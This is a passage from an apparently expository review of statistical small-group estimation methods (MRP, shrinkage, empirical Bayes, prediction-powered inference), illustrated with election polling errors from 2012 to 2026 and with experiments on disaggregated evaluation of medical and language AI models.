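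Wang and colleagues also compared their estimates for demographic groups with the 2012 exit poll. The median difference was 1.5 points for groups with one characteristic, such as women, and 2.4 points for 149 groups with two. They estimated Obama's support among women aged 65 and over at 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll. The largest differences were in small groups such as liberal Republicans, for which the exit poll is also less reliable. But there were also large differences for some large groups, including 7 points for white moderates.

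An AI evaluator can't count on MRP working this well on every skewed sample. The Xbox sample was so large that the 7% who were women numbered about 24,000, which is 12 times the total in an evaluation with 2,000 raters. The researchers also knew each person's party and previous vote, which are very strong predictors of the next vote. Among people who matched on both, owning a games console may have had little to do with support for Obama. But people who are willing to test chatbots could easily have different opinions about them from people who aren't, even if they have the same age, education and party.

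The Xbox data also showed that a change in who responds can look like a change in opinion. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) also adjusted the estimates for party affiliation and found that much of the apparent movement during the campaign came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans answered. The same could happen when a developer compares two versions of a model several months apart. If the new version attracts more enthusiastic raters, its agreement score will rise even if its answers are no better.

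### British forecasts from 2017 to 2024

MRP suits British general elections because each of the 632 constituencies in England, Scotland and Wales elects its own member of parliament, and a survey of 30,000 people reaches fewer than 50 in the average constituency. The polling company YouGov (2024) reports that its MRP model correctly predicted the winner in 92% of constituencies in 2024, the same share as in 2017.

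Another company, Survation, had a model in 2019 that was broadly right about the national vote but less accurate in individual constituencies. *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem* (Hanretty, 2024) gives its typical constituency errors as almost 5 points for Labour and the Conservatives and more than 7 for the Scottish National Party.

In 2024 Survation got the national vote wrong as well. It correctly forecast a large Labour majority, but greatly overstated it:

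| Party | Forecast seats | 95% interval | Actual seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 470 | 439 to 500 | 411 |
| Conservative | 68 | 40 to 100 | 121 |
| Liberal Democrat | 59 | 48 to 70 | 71 |
| Reform UK | 15 | 5 to 27 | 4 |
| Scottish National Party | 14 | 7 to 23 | 10 |

Only the Scottish National Party's seat total fell within its predicted interval. The model's estimated chance of Labour winning fewer than 418 seats was close to zero. It overestimated Labour's national vote share by 6 points (40.7%, against an actual 34.7%) and underestimated the Conservatives' by about 2 points.

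Hanretty, who worked on the forecast, compared it with uniform national swing, the traditional way to turn a national poll into local predictions. This method adds the national change in each party's vote since the last election to the party's previous result in every constituency. MRP was clearly better at predicting local vote shares, with a typical error of 5.55 points compared with 7.61. Its advantage on seat totals was small, and uniform swing's forecast of 379 seats for Labour was closer to the actual result than MRP's.

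Hanretty then looked for the cause of the error. Changing how sure respondents had to be of voting to count as voters made almost no difference to the national shares. Older interviews didn't explain the overestimate for Labour either, because its estimated share was much the same with recent data alone.

Correcting the party shares changed the seat forecast substantially. Hanretty weighted each respondent by their party's actual national share divided by its forecast share, so a Labour supporter counted for about 0.85 of a person (34.7 / 40.7). With these weights, the model predicted about 406 seats for Labour, 113 for the Conservatives and 66 for the Liberal Democrats, and the actual totals all fell within the new intervals. He concluded that Survation mainly failed in estimating the national vote, rather than in translating it into local results.

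The local estimates improved much less. Their typical error fell from 5.55 points to 5.08, so the correction removed only about a sixth of the squared error. Most of the local errors therefore had some other cause, but they largely cancelled out in the seat totals. Similarly, when an AI evaluator corrects a panel's overall agreement rate, the average across groups could become almost exactly right while the estimates for individual groups remain nearly as wrong as before.

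Ordinary national polls also overestimated Labour, so MRP can't have been the main cause of the national error. The Week in Polls' *How did the pollsters do at the general election?* (2024) reports that the final polls gave Labour leads of 15 to 25 points, when its actual lead was between 10 and 11. The British Polling Council's *The 2024 General Election*, a collection of pollsters' own reviews, treats the overstatement as an industry-wide problem.

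One likely reason is that people who follow politics closely are more willing to answer political surveys, and in 2024 they were also more likely to support Labour. Focaldata's *Review into our performance at the 2024 UK general election* (2025) reanalysed the company's last conventional poll, which had Labour at about 40%. Weighting by 2019 vote reduced this to about 39%, and also weighting by interest in politics reduced it to about 38%. Some of the remaining error probably came from late changes of mind. When YouGov asked the same people again after the election, Labour's share was 2.4 points lower than in its final poll.

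To adjust for chatbot use in the same way, an AI evaluator would need a figure for how often people in the whole population use chatbots, taken from a survey that relies less on enthusiasts.

### Attenuation and unwinding

British forecasters have also had to deal with attenuation, an error that MRP itself can cause, in which estimates are too high where the true value is low and too low where it is high. Shrinkage tends to produce attenuation, especially when the regression leaves out important local differences.

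Suppose a party's true vote shares in three constituencies are 10%, 25% and 40%, but MRP estimates 15%, 25% and 35%. The average is right, but if the party needs 38% to win a seat, the forecast will show it winning none when it actually wins one.

YouGov corrected for this in 2024 with a method it calls unwinding. The algorithm uses past elections to estimate how widely each party's vote usually varies between constituencies, then adjusts the posterior draws to have a similar spread. In the example above, a simple version would multiply each estimate's distance from the average by 1.5, which would restore the true values. YouGov says the method helped it correctly call several Conservative seats, including Huntingdon and Broxbourne.

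Hanretty objects that unwinding can hide a bad sample. Survation's estimates showed signs of attenuation before he corrected the national shares, but none afterwards for the three parties with the most seats. The corrected model also had a much smaller local error than uniform swing with the same national shares (5.08 points compared with 7.07), so he saw no reason to move its estimates closer to a uniform swing. He suspects that some companies got good seat totals because an error in the make-up of their samples partly offset an error in how their models turned votes into seats.

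YouGov's figures are consistent with this explanation. It overestimated Labour's vote share by about 4 points, but its forecast of 431 seats was only 19 too high. Survation, which did not use unwinding, overestimated Labour's share by 6 points and its seats by 59. But the two companies had different samples and models, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from unwinding.

There is also evidence that attenuation was real for some parties. Hanretty still found it for the Greens and Reform UK after correcting the national vote. Focaldata developed a method called "regradienting", which estimates the spread from the survey instead of past elections, and found it more accurate for five of the seven main parties. But Focaldata ran this test after the results were known, and had not fully implemented the method in its published forecast.

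AI evaluators rarely have a record comparable to a century of election results from which to learn the normal spread between groups. If they borrow the spread from an evaluation of an older model, they assume that groups disagree as much about the new one. But the developer may have trained the new model to reduce those differences, and unwinding would then put them back into the estimates. Estimating the spread from the current ratings is safer, as long as the evaluator first removes the part due to sampling error.

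### American polls in 2016, 2020 and 2024

US polls understated support for Donald Trump in three consecutive presidential elections. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for US pollsters, reviewed each of them. The most recent review, by Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, gives these averages for public polls in the last two weeks of each campaign, including races for Congress and state governor:

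| Year | Average error on the margin | Average overstatement of the Democratic margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 2020 | 5.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 2024 | 3.3 points | 2.7 points |

The margin is the difference between the two main candidates' shares, so a 4-point error in the margin can mean that each share is wrong by only 2 points.

Most of these polls used conventional weighting, so their errors are better evidence about samples than about MRP. The errors are still relevant to MRP because it relies on the same kinds of respondents.

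Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, could explain much of the polling error that year. They found that national polls were accurate, giving Hillary Clinton a lead of about 3 points when she won the popular vote by 2. The serious errors were in states such as Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania. Many state polls included too many graduates, who were more likely to support Clinton, and did not weight by education to correct for this.

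Late decisions also mattered. About 13% of Wisconsin's voters made up their minds in the final week, and they favoured Trump by nearly 30 points. If the polls had recorded these voters as evenly split, their choices would account for about 4 points of the roughly 7-point error in the state's average polling margin. Kennedy and colleagues found little evidence for the popular theory that people had hidden their support for Trump from pollsters.

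MRP did better in a separate analysis of 2016 that used a better sample. *Predicting 2016 State Presidential Election Results with a National Tracking Poll* (Kiewiet de Jonge and Langer, 2017) applied it to 9,485 interviews from a national telephone poll that dialled random numbers. The median state had only 133 respondents. The model picked the winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.), compared with 46 for three leading forecasts based on many polls and 43 for YouGov's MRP model, which used a large opt-in sample. The typical error on the margin was 5.8 points, compared with 7.6 for YouGov.

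The better sample was probably one reason for the difference, but the models also differed, including in how they estimated turnout. The choice of predictors also mattered. Without any state-level predictors, Kiewiet de Jonge and Langer got 45 contests right. Adding the 2012 vote raised this to 47, and adding each state's ethnic and religious make-up raised it to 50. They did not publish their estimates before the election, and they acknowledge that they were probably lucky to miss only one state.

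In 2020, national polls had their largest error in 40 years, overstating Joe Biden's margin by 3.9 points on average, and reviewers could not fully explain why. Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues (2022), in *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, ruled out the main explanations for the 2016 polling errors. Few voters decided late, and those who did were no more likely to choose Trump. Of the 317 state polls that described their weighting, 92% adjusted for education. Reweighting the data to match the election result hardly changed the demographic mix, so the polls had roughly the right numbers of people by age, ethnicity and education.

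The remaining suspicion was that, within each group, the people who answered polls voted differently from those who didn't. Suppose Republicans make up 40% of voters and 95% of them support Trump, but only 90% of those who answer polls do. A poll with the right share of Republicans would understate Trump's vote by 2 points and overstate Biden's margin by 4. This would be a failure of ignorable selection, and MRP would make the same error even if it adjusted for party.

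The reviewers could not test this explanation because they did not know how people who refused to take part had voted. They found that weighting by party and the 2016 vote did not fully correct the error. Polls also overstated Biden's margin by more in states that Trump had won comfortably in 2016 (5.3 points) than in states that Hillary Clinton had won comfortably (3.5 points).

Polls were more accurate in 2024, and adjusting for past votes was probably part of the reason. Pasek and colleagues reanalysed dozens of surveys and found that they overstated the Democratic margin by an average of 8.6 points without weights, 5.5 with demographic weights, and 3.4 with weights for both demographics and 2020 vote. But published polls that used past vote were not consistently more accurate. People can misremember their vote, and pollsters who make their sample match the previous electorate may miss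 a change in who turns out.

The review also found that polls overstated Democratic support in the most Republican counties and slightly overstated Republican support in the most Democratic ones, a pattern that looks like attenuation. The figures were weighted averages of respondents' answers, so a more likely cause than shrinkage is that Republicans in Republican areas were harder to reach than their Democratic neighbours. An AI evaluator whose estimates look too similar across groups should therefore check who took part before changing the regression.

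Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, measured how much selection bias remained in a 2024 survey of 60,000 Americans chosen from YouGov's panel to resemble a representative sample of adults. Before weighting, and after an adjustment for turnout, the correlation between taking part and voting for Trump was −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. With nonvoters included, the 4,035 interviews in California were no more informative about Trump's vote share than a random sample of 13 people.

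Chooi then used the average correlation from 2016 to correct the 2024 figures. The correction used only information available before the election and reduced the typical state error for Trump's share from 13 points to 5. It worked because the bias was similar in both years. An AI developer could try something similar by comparing an opt-in panel with a random sample once and using the measured bias to correct later evaluations. But if the panel or people's reasons for joining it had changed, the correction could make the results worse.

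### The 2026 midterms

The direction of the polling error reversed in November 2026. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, reports that polls in the last three weeks had Democrats ahead by about 9 points in the national vote for the House of Representatives, but they were on course to win by about 14. Across the individual races and the national House vote, Democrats beat their polling averages by an average of 3.5 points. The typical error since 1998 was 2.8 points.

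Some state errors were much larger. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) compares polling averages with preliminary counts. The averages understated the Democratic margin by 9.5 points in the Texas Senate race and 9.4 in Georgia's. In South Carolina's Senate race, they had the Republican ahead by 2.6 points, but the Democrat led the count by 4.4.

Morris thinks most of the error came from the turnout models pollsters use to decide which respondents are likely to vote. His evidence comes mainly from a poll he runs regularly. He had weighted all adults to match the 2024 result, which Trump won by 1.5 points, but among those who said they would definitely vote in 2026, Kamala Harris had beaten Trump by 5.2 points. That is close to her lead of about 5 points in the Voter Poll, a large survey of people who voted. In September and October, these definite voters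 favoured Democrats for the House by 15.2 points, close to the projected result.

The main alternative explanation is non-response: Democrats, or people switching to them, may have been less willing to answer polls than others with the same demographics and party. Morris argues that his sample shows no sign of this. For example, 9% of its Trump voters who were certain to vote planned to support Democrats, compared with 7% in the Voter Poll. But this test depends on another survey and on people's memory of their past vote, and it covers only one company's respondents. Morris acknowledges that it can't rule out every kind of non-response.

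Adjustment to past vote is another possible cause of the midterm polling errors. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, cites a Pew analysis that found nearly 70% of national polls used party or past vote in their weighting in 2024. The Washington Post had warned before the midterms that such polls could underestimate Democrats if many Trump voters stayed at home.

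By a rough calculation, this effect could be larger than the whole error in the national House polls. If a pollster weighted likely voters to match Trump's 1.5-point win in 2024, but the people who voted in 2026 had favoured Harris by 5 points, about 3% of the sample's weight would move from Harris voters to Trump voters. In the Voter Poll, Harris voters supported Democrats by 97% to 2%, and Trump voters supported Republicans by 91% to 7%. The wrong target would therefore reduce the Democratic lead by almost 6 points, assuming everyone in the electorate had also voted in 2024.

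This shows that pollsters can make the same mistake with past-vote weighting as with a poor turnout model, which is to assume that the next electorate will resemble the last one. But they could weight all adults to the 2024 result, as Morris did, without assuming that the same people would vote again, so this does not show that most pollsters made that mistake.

MRP is just as vulnerable if its cell sizes describe the previous electorate. Evaluators who want to represent a chatbot's users face a similar problem. If many older people have started using the chatbot since last year, weighting raters to match last year's users will give older people too little weight in the score.

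### When the total is right and the groups are wrong

A poll's estimate for a small group can be badly wrong without much effect on the national figure. The 2024 polls mostly agreed that the race between Harris and Trump was close, but Pasek and colleagues found that some showed Harris winning Hispanic voters by 25 points, while others showed her losing them. If Hispanic voters are 10% of the electorate, a 25-point error in their margin changes the national margin by only 2.5 points, and an opposite error in another group can cancel that out.

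The estimates for young adults, white graduates and independents also varied by 15 to 20 points between pollsters. Small samples explain some of the variation, but pollsters differed in their sampling frames, questions, definitions of groups and weighting. Weighting by past vote can bring the national estimates closer together without making the group estimates accurate, because many combinations of group estimates produce the same national estimate.

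Researchers also can't always tell which estimate for a group is right. In 2016, Hillary Clinton led among graduates by 18 points in Kiewiet de Jonge and Langer's MRP model and by 10 in the national exit poll. Among white women with degrees, her lead was 18 points in the model and 7 in the exit poll. The model predicted state results well, which gives it some credibility, but it could have done so with the wrong mix of group preferences. This uncertainty also limits what the close match between the Xbox estimates and the 2012 exit poll can prove.

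Constituency results can give clearer evidence when a group is concentrated in a few places. Survation's errors in 2024 were larger in constituencies with more ethnic minority residents, and many of its worst errors were where a strong independent candidate stood. YouGov called 92% of all seats correctly, but it also underestimated how far Labour would fall in some constituencies with many ethnic minority voters.

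One possible reason is that the models took more account of ethnicity than of religion. The Week in Polls quotes an analysis by Martin Rosenbaum, who found that the models generally missed the success of independents who appealed largely to Muslim voters. Twelve of 13 models also predicted that the Conservatives would lose Harrow East, which has a large Hindu population, but the party increased its majority there.

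A category such as "Asian" can hide both changes, just as merging small groups can. More respondents would make the category's average more precise but would not separate the groups. Separating them would require adding religion to the model as a characteristic, along with data on how many people of each religion live in each constituency.

An AI evaluation could fail in the same way if it groups recent immigrants with people whose families have spoken English for generations, or devout members of a religion with people who rarely practise it. Checking the overall agreement rate against a high-quality random sample would not reveal the mistake. Pasek and colleagues recommend multilevel methods for small groups, along with outside benchmarks and extra recruitment of people who are hard to poll. For an AI evaluator, that means asking raters about characteristics likely to affect their judgements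 of the model, and paying for enough raters in at least some of the small groups to compare direct estimates with MRP's predictions.

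## Experiments on AI evaluation data with known group results

Paying for extra raters from small groups is the most convincing way to check estimates for those groups, but it is expensive. AI researchers have mostly used a cheaper check that resembles the resampling tests in polling. They take an evaluation large enough to measure every group's result directly, hide most of the data, estimate each group's result from the rest, and compare these estimates with the direct measurements. The groups can be subjects, kinds of patients or kinds of raters, because the estimation methods work the same way for each.

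### Modelling an AI model's risk scores

Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, developed a method for medical AI models that give each patient a risk score. They wanted to know, for example, the false positive rate in each group, which is the share of healthy people whom the AI model wrongly flags as being at risk. A direct estimate for Black men aged 39 to 52 would use only the healthy men in that group. Miller and colleagues instead fit one regression to the scores of all the patients:

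$$S_i \sim N(\mu_{a,x,y},\ \sigma^2)$$

Here *S* is the score that the AI model gives patient *i*. Its average depends on the patient's demographic group *a*, other facts *x* such as blood pressure, and whether the patient had the condition, *y*. The researchers use the regression to simulate many scores for each patient, and count how often people in the group without the condition score high enough to be flagged. The simulated scores also give the positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who have the condition) and the AUC (the chance that a person with the condition scores higher than one without it).

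One test simulated five million people with the demographic make-up of the United States and six AI models that predicted their risk of heart disease. With a sample of 10,000 people, at least one version of the regression was more accurate than the direct estimates for every AI model, with the largest improvements for the smallest groups. But when an AI model's scores depended on combinations of traits, such as age and ethnicity, a regression without interactions had much larger errors in the AUC than the direct estimates, even for some large groups.

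Miller and colleagues propose checking for this by comparing how well the regression and a smooth curve fitted to the group's own scores predict held-out scores. If the curve does better, the evaluator should change the regression or go back to the direct estimate. In the simulations, this check flagged the regression that had failed.

They also used records of 96,229 hospital admissions of people with diabetes and drew samples of 5,000. Estimates for small groups again improved most, but the intervals were often far too narrow. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value.

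| Method | AUC | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimates | 95% | 58% | 53% |
| Multilevel regression with interactions | 86% | 49% | 69% |
| Regression on demographics and outcome only | 22% | 18% | 54% |

The direct estimates also did badly on two of the three measures, probably because their intervals came from a bootstrap. If a small group contains no false positives, every resample of it will also contain none, and the interval will have zero width.

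### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues model each group's result rather than each person's score, so their method also works when the AI model gives no scores. It starts from the direct estimates and fits a regression that predicts them. The predictors are the group's characteristics, such as its age band, and averages of other facts, such as how often its members had been in hospital. Each group also has an indicator of its own, which can account for anything the other predictors miss. The regression minimises

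$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{\sigma^2}\left(\theta_0+\theta\cdot\phi_a-Z_a\right)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$$

Here *Z* is the direct estimate for group *a*, *n* is the group's size, *φ* is its list of predictors and *θ* holds their coefficients. The first part measures how far the predictions are from the direct estimates, with more weight on large groups. The second part penalizes every coefficient that differs from zero. If *λ* is zero, the group indicators reproduce the direct estimates exactly. If *λ* is very large, all the coefficients are zero and every group gets the same average. The researchers choose a value in between by cross-validation, repeatedly setting aside a tenth of the data and checking which value predicts it best. A group's estimate therefore departs from what its characteristics predict only when its own data are strong enough to outweigh the penalty.

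Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 admissions from the same diabetes records as the ground truth and drew 20 samples of 5,000 from them. Nearly half of the 32 groups had fewer than 25 admissions in a sample. Structured regression was substantially more accurate than both the direct estimates and the method of Miller and colleagues, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, averaged over all groups, and were up to 20% narrower than those around the direct estimates.

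Two simpler methods, which pull every group's estimate towards the overall average without using any predictors, did about as well. That may be because the groups did not differ much. On three of the six performance measures, statistical tests detected no difference between groups, although Herlihy and colleagues caution that the samples were too small to show that the groups were equal. If the groups' true results are nearly the same, pulling the estimates together does little harm, and the test can't show how accurate the estimates would be for a group that the AI model serves very badly.

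One of their findings is useful even to an evaluator who reports only direct estimates. Intervals based on each group's own variance were too narrow, but estimating a single variance from all the groups and dividing it by each group's size made them accurate. A group whose four raters all agree has zero variance of its own, so its estimate would appear to have no sampling error, and using the shared variance corrects this.

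### Balancing direct estimates against predictions

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) estimates how accurately language models answer questions on particular topics. Its method, called empirical Bayes, uses the same weighted average as the Fay-Herriot model but replaces the linear regression with a more flexible machine-learning one. To keep the regression from fitting noise in the groups it predicts, the researchers split the groups into two halves, fit the regression on one half, use it to predict the other, and then swap the halves. The gaps between these predictions and the direct estimates, after subtracting sampling error, are used to judge how far to trust the predictions.

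The researchers tested four small language models, now long superseded, on 12 multiple-choice datasets and drew 1,000 samples from each. The mean squared error was on average 30% lower than for the direct estimates and 20% lower than for the regression alone. Asking 43% more questions per group would improve the direct estimates by the same 30%. In another experiment, all the groups had the same number of questions. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the direct estimate's, taking the median over the datasets.

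| Questions per group | Regression alone | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

As groups grow, the regression alone compares less well with the direct estimates, because its bias remains while they improve. Empirical Bayes mostly avoids this problem by giving more weight to the direct estimates for larger groups.

The method did not help everywhere. On the text-generation tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests where most groups had plenty of questions, the typical error rose from about 3 percentage points to 4. The regression's typical error there was 14 points, so giving it even a small weight made the estimates less accurate.

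In most of the multiple-choice experiments, at least 90% of the 95% intervals contained the true value, and the intervals were on average 20% narrower than those around the direct estimates. As with other shrinkage methods, the coverage holds only on average across groups. Fogliato and colleagues warn that evaluators who use the intervals to test a claim about one group may draw false conclusions.

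Their experiment most similar to an evaluation of small demographic groups used eight prediction tasks about people, such as whether they had a job or would reoffend, with groups defined by characteristics such as ethnicity, age and sex. Empirical Bayes was at least as accurate as both alternatives on six tasks. On the other two, which had fewer than ten groups each, the regression alone was more accurate, probably because so few groups give little information about how much groups differ. The researchers excluded groups with fewer than 20 people, so the experiment did not cover the groups for which evaluators most need help.

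### Why the predictors matter more than the pooling

In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) measured how much each part of such a method contributes. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 language model on 34 types of task from a public leaderboard. They drew 100 samples of 932 questions each, about 27 per task type, from the full set of 9,324. Their predictor was each question's difficulty, measured by the share of earlier models that had answered it correctly.

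| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Direct estimates | 8.2 points |
| Shrinkage towards the overall average | 8.0 points |
| Shrinkage towards a prediction from difficulty | 6.7 points |
| The same, after adjusting the direct estimates for the difficulty of the sampled questions | 6.1 points |
| The same, with extra sharing between task types from the same benchmark | 5.9 points |

Coverage was between 93% and 95% for every method. Shrinkage without a predictor barely improved the estimates, whereas on the diabetes records it worked about as well as structured regression. This is probably because phi-4's accuracy varied much more between tasks than the medical AI's performance did between groups of patients, so the overall average poorly predicted accuracy on any one task. As in the polling tests, the quality of the estimates for small groups depended on the quality of the information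 used to predict them.

It is also hard to tell in advance which predictor will help. Kawano and colleagues tried replacing question difficulty with the answers of one earlier model, testing a mathematics specialist and a small general-purpose model separately. Both predicted phi-4's success on individual questions about equally well, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. But shrinkage towards predictions from the general-purpose model reduced the error from 8.2 to 7.2 points, while using the specialist reduced it only to 7.8. The specialist was good at mathematics but poor at following instructions, so its average on a type of task was less useful for predicting phi-4's.

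Another source of predictions is someone else's evaluation of the same AI model. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, consider several companies that have bought one AI model and each test it on their own customers. For groups defined by sex *s* and age *a*, they treat the true result as a sum of random effects:

$$\mu_{s,a}=\theta_{s,a}+\tau_0\zeta+\tau_{\text{sex}}\zeta_s+\tau_{\text{age}}\zeta_a+\tau_{\text{both}}\zeta_{s,a}$$

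Each *ζ* is a random draw with a standard deviation of 1, and each *τ* sets how much the results vary for that reason. If *τ* for the combination is small, the method estimates older women's results mainly from those of older people and of women. Other companies' results help set the starting values *θ* and the sizes of the effects. The companies need to share only each group's average and size, plus an estimate of the variance, not their customers' records. Using this information improved accuracy in every setting Khodak and colleagues tried, even with data from just one other company. With a single company's data, the method always performed at least about as well as the strongest competing methods, and clearly better in some settings with intersecting groups.

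Evaluators can also use unlabelled cases. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) did so with hospital records and, compared with using the labelled records alone, cut the error of group estimates by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age. The improvements were smaller for the characteristics that usually divide patients into more and smaller groups.

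### Does shrinkage hide the worst-served groups?

The main results of all these experiments are averages over groups. In their review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) warn that choosing a method for its average accuracy can hide errors for a small group.

Herlihy and colleagues also analysed five commercial speech-recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings of 105 Black and white speakers. The systems made the most errors on Black men and the fewest on white women. Structured regression kept that order but moved both groups towards the average, which narrowed the gap between them. Recordings of the same person are not independent, so the researchers repeated the analysis with each speaker as one observation. This made the samples much smaller and the shrinkage stronger. The researchers had no larger dataset to supply the true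 error rates, so some of the shrinkage may have been a correct adjustment for noise.

Fogliato and colleagues' results suggest a greater risk. Their regression relied mainly on which language model was answering and how confident it was, and hardly at all on the topic. For groups of 15 questions or fewer, the final estimates mostly followed the regression. So if a model was unusually bad at a topic with ten questions, its estimated accuracy on that topic would still have been close to its overall accuracy.

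But shrinkage can make the worst group easier to find. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated clinical trials with 25 patient subgroups, one of which truly had the worst result. Shrinkage methods identified that subgroup 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 51% for the direct estimates.

Either outcome is possible, depending on the size of the worst group. Suppose 30 groups have ten raters each and a true match rate of 75%, while one group has 200 raters and a true rate of 60%. At least one of the small groups will have a match rate of 50% or lower by chance about 91% of the time, so the group with the lowest direct estimate will nearly always be the wrong one. If true rates typically differ by 5 points, shrinkage raises a small group's 50% to about 72% but the large group's 60% only to about 64%, which correctly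 ranks the large group last.

Now suppose the group at 60% has only ten raters, and the group with 200 raters is at 70%. After shrinkage, the small group's estimate will average about 73% and the large group's about 71%. Allowing for sampling error in both groups, the small group will appear worse served only about 27% of the time, compared with about 72% of the time with direct estimates. Shrinkage thus reduces false alarms about small groups, but it also causes evaluators to miss some real problems in them.

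Direct estimates don't solve this either, because a group can be too small to provide evidence of unequal treatment. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a group's results must be, given its size, to count as such evidence. With only a few people, even the largest possible gap may not be enough. For example, if 75% of all raters agree with a model, both members of a group of two would disagree by chance about 6% of the time. Evaluators looking for badly served groups should therefore publish the direct estimate, the shrunken estimate and the group's size together, and recruit more people wherever the two estimates are far apart.

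### From right answers to opinions

Most of these experiments used tasks where the right answer doesn't depend on who grades it, such as whether a patient returned to hospital or whether a mathematics answer is correct. A claim about a group's opinion can only be checked against what the group's members think.

The true result is harder to establish for small groups. The six Hispanic women over 80 in a sample of 5,000 admissions correspond to roughly 90 admissions in the full diabetes records, enough for a usable comparison. But if an opinion survey has only 25 members of a group, an estimate from the full data would still have a standard error of about 10 points. Evaluators can therefore test a method against hidden data only for groups that are already fairly large, and must assume that it works equally well for smaller ones.

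Good predictors are also harder to find. Thousands of earlier models had already answered the leaderboard's questions, but evaluators rarely have comparable data on how each group of people judges a model's answers.

Kawano and colleagues came closest to testing the methods on opinions. They used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 responses from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. They hid 90% of the ratings and estimated each model's average rating in three types of conversation. The typical error was 2.5 points for the direct estimates and 1.5 for the best shrinkage method, and 94% of that method's intervals contained the true average. However, the study grouped ratings by type of conversation rather than by type of rater. The best method also used whether the participant had chosen the response over the alternatives, which is itself part of the participant's opinion.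 When the only predictor was another language model's estimate of each rating, the lowest typical error was 1.9 points.

An evaluator with one sample has no hidden answers to check against, and the same study offers a partial solution. The evaluator can set aside a fifth of the ratings in each group, estimate the results from the rest, and compare those estimates with the ratings set aside. But the ratings set aside are noisy too, so the plain comparison overstated the chosen method's error fourfold. Kawano and colleagues derived a correction that subtracts the noise, and their corrected figure was only 7% too high. This checks the average error across groups, so it doesn't show whether the estimate for any one group is right.

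It also works only if the sample is random, as do all the hidden-data tests described here. To show the effect of non-random sampling, Kawano and colleagues drew samples from PRISM in which responses that participants had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as those they had chosen. The resulting bias was similar to that of a typical opt-in panel, and larger samples did not reduce it. Coverage fell well below 95%, whereas it had been close to 95% for every method with random samples from the same data. Adjusting the estimates with another model's predicted ratings would not have solved the problem, because those predictions differed by only 5 points between chosen and rejected responses, while the participants' own ratings differed by 28.

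## Using AI predictions to stretch small samples

The regression in the PRISM experiments used another language model's predicted ratings as one of its inputs. A more direct approach is to have a language model predict every answer a group's members would give, then correct those predictions with the few human answers available.

The idea of simulating small groups is older than language models. For John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign, a company called Simulmatics sorted American voters into 480 types and used pooled polls to simulate how opinion would shift if Kennedy changed his positions. Simmons and Hare (2023) recount this history in *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models*, a review that treats MRP as the standard tool for simulating small groups and language models as a possible new one.

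### Prediction-powered inference

The usual way to correct the predictions is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The estimate is the average prediction over everything of interest, plus the average error where human answers exist:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \bar{\hat y}_{\text{all}} + \left(\bar y_S-\bar{\hat y}_S\right)$$

Here *ŷ* is a prediction, *y* is a human answer, and *S* is the random sample of *n* cases that people have also judged. A bar means an average over all the cases or over the sample.

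Suppose a chatbot has given 1,000 replies, and an evaluator wants to know what share of them a group's members would call harmful. A language model predicts 30% for the full set. Fifty randomly chosen members of the group then judge one randomly chosen reply each, and 38% of them say "harmful". The model had predicted 28% for those 50 replies, which was 10 points too low, so the PPI estimate is 30 + 10, or 40%. This is slightly above the direct estimate of 38% because the model predicted a slightly lower share for the 50 replies than for the full set.

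Survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1970s. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that it matches, term by term, the difference estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. Their method used census facts about everyone in a population, a regression that predicted answers from those facts, and true answers from a sample. PPI replaces the census facts with text and the regression with an AI model. Both methods give estimates that are right on average however bad the predictions are, which is PPI's main selling point.

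Poststratification is a special case of PPI. If the prediction for each person is the average answer of the respondents in that person's cell, the errors in each cell average to zero, so the second term is zero and the first is the poststratified estimate. MRP also averages predictions over the population, but it has no second term. This makes it more stable than PPI in small groups, but it also means that any errors in the regression go uncorrected.

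Bad predictions don't bias PPI, but they can make it less precise than ignoring the AI model altogether. A later version called PPI++ therefore gives the predictions a weight, *λ*:

$$\hat\theta_{\lambda} = \bar y_S + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat y}_{\text{all}} - \bar{\hat y}_S\right),\qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(y,\hat y)}{\text{Var}(\hat y)}$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 gives the direct estimate. Mozer shows that this version also matches an older method, the generalized regression estimator.

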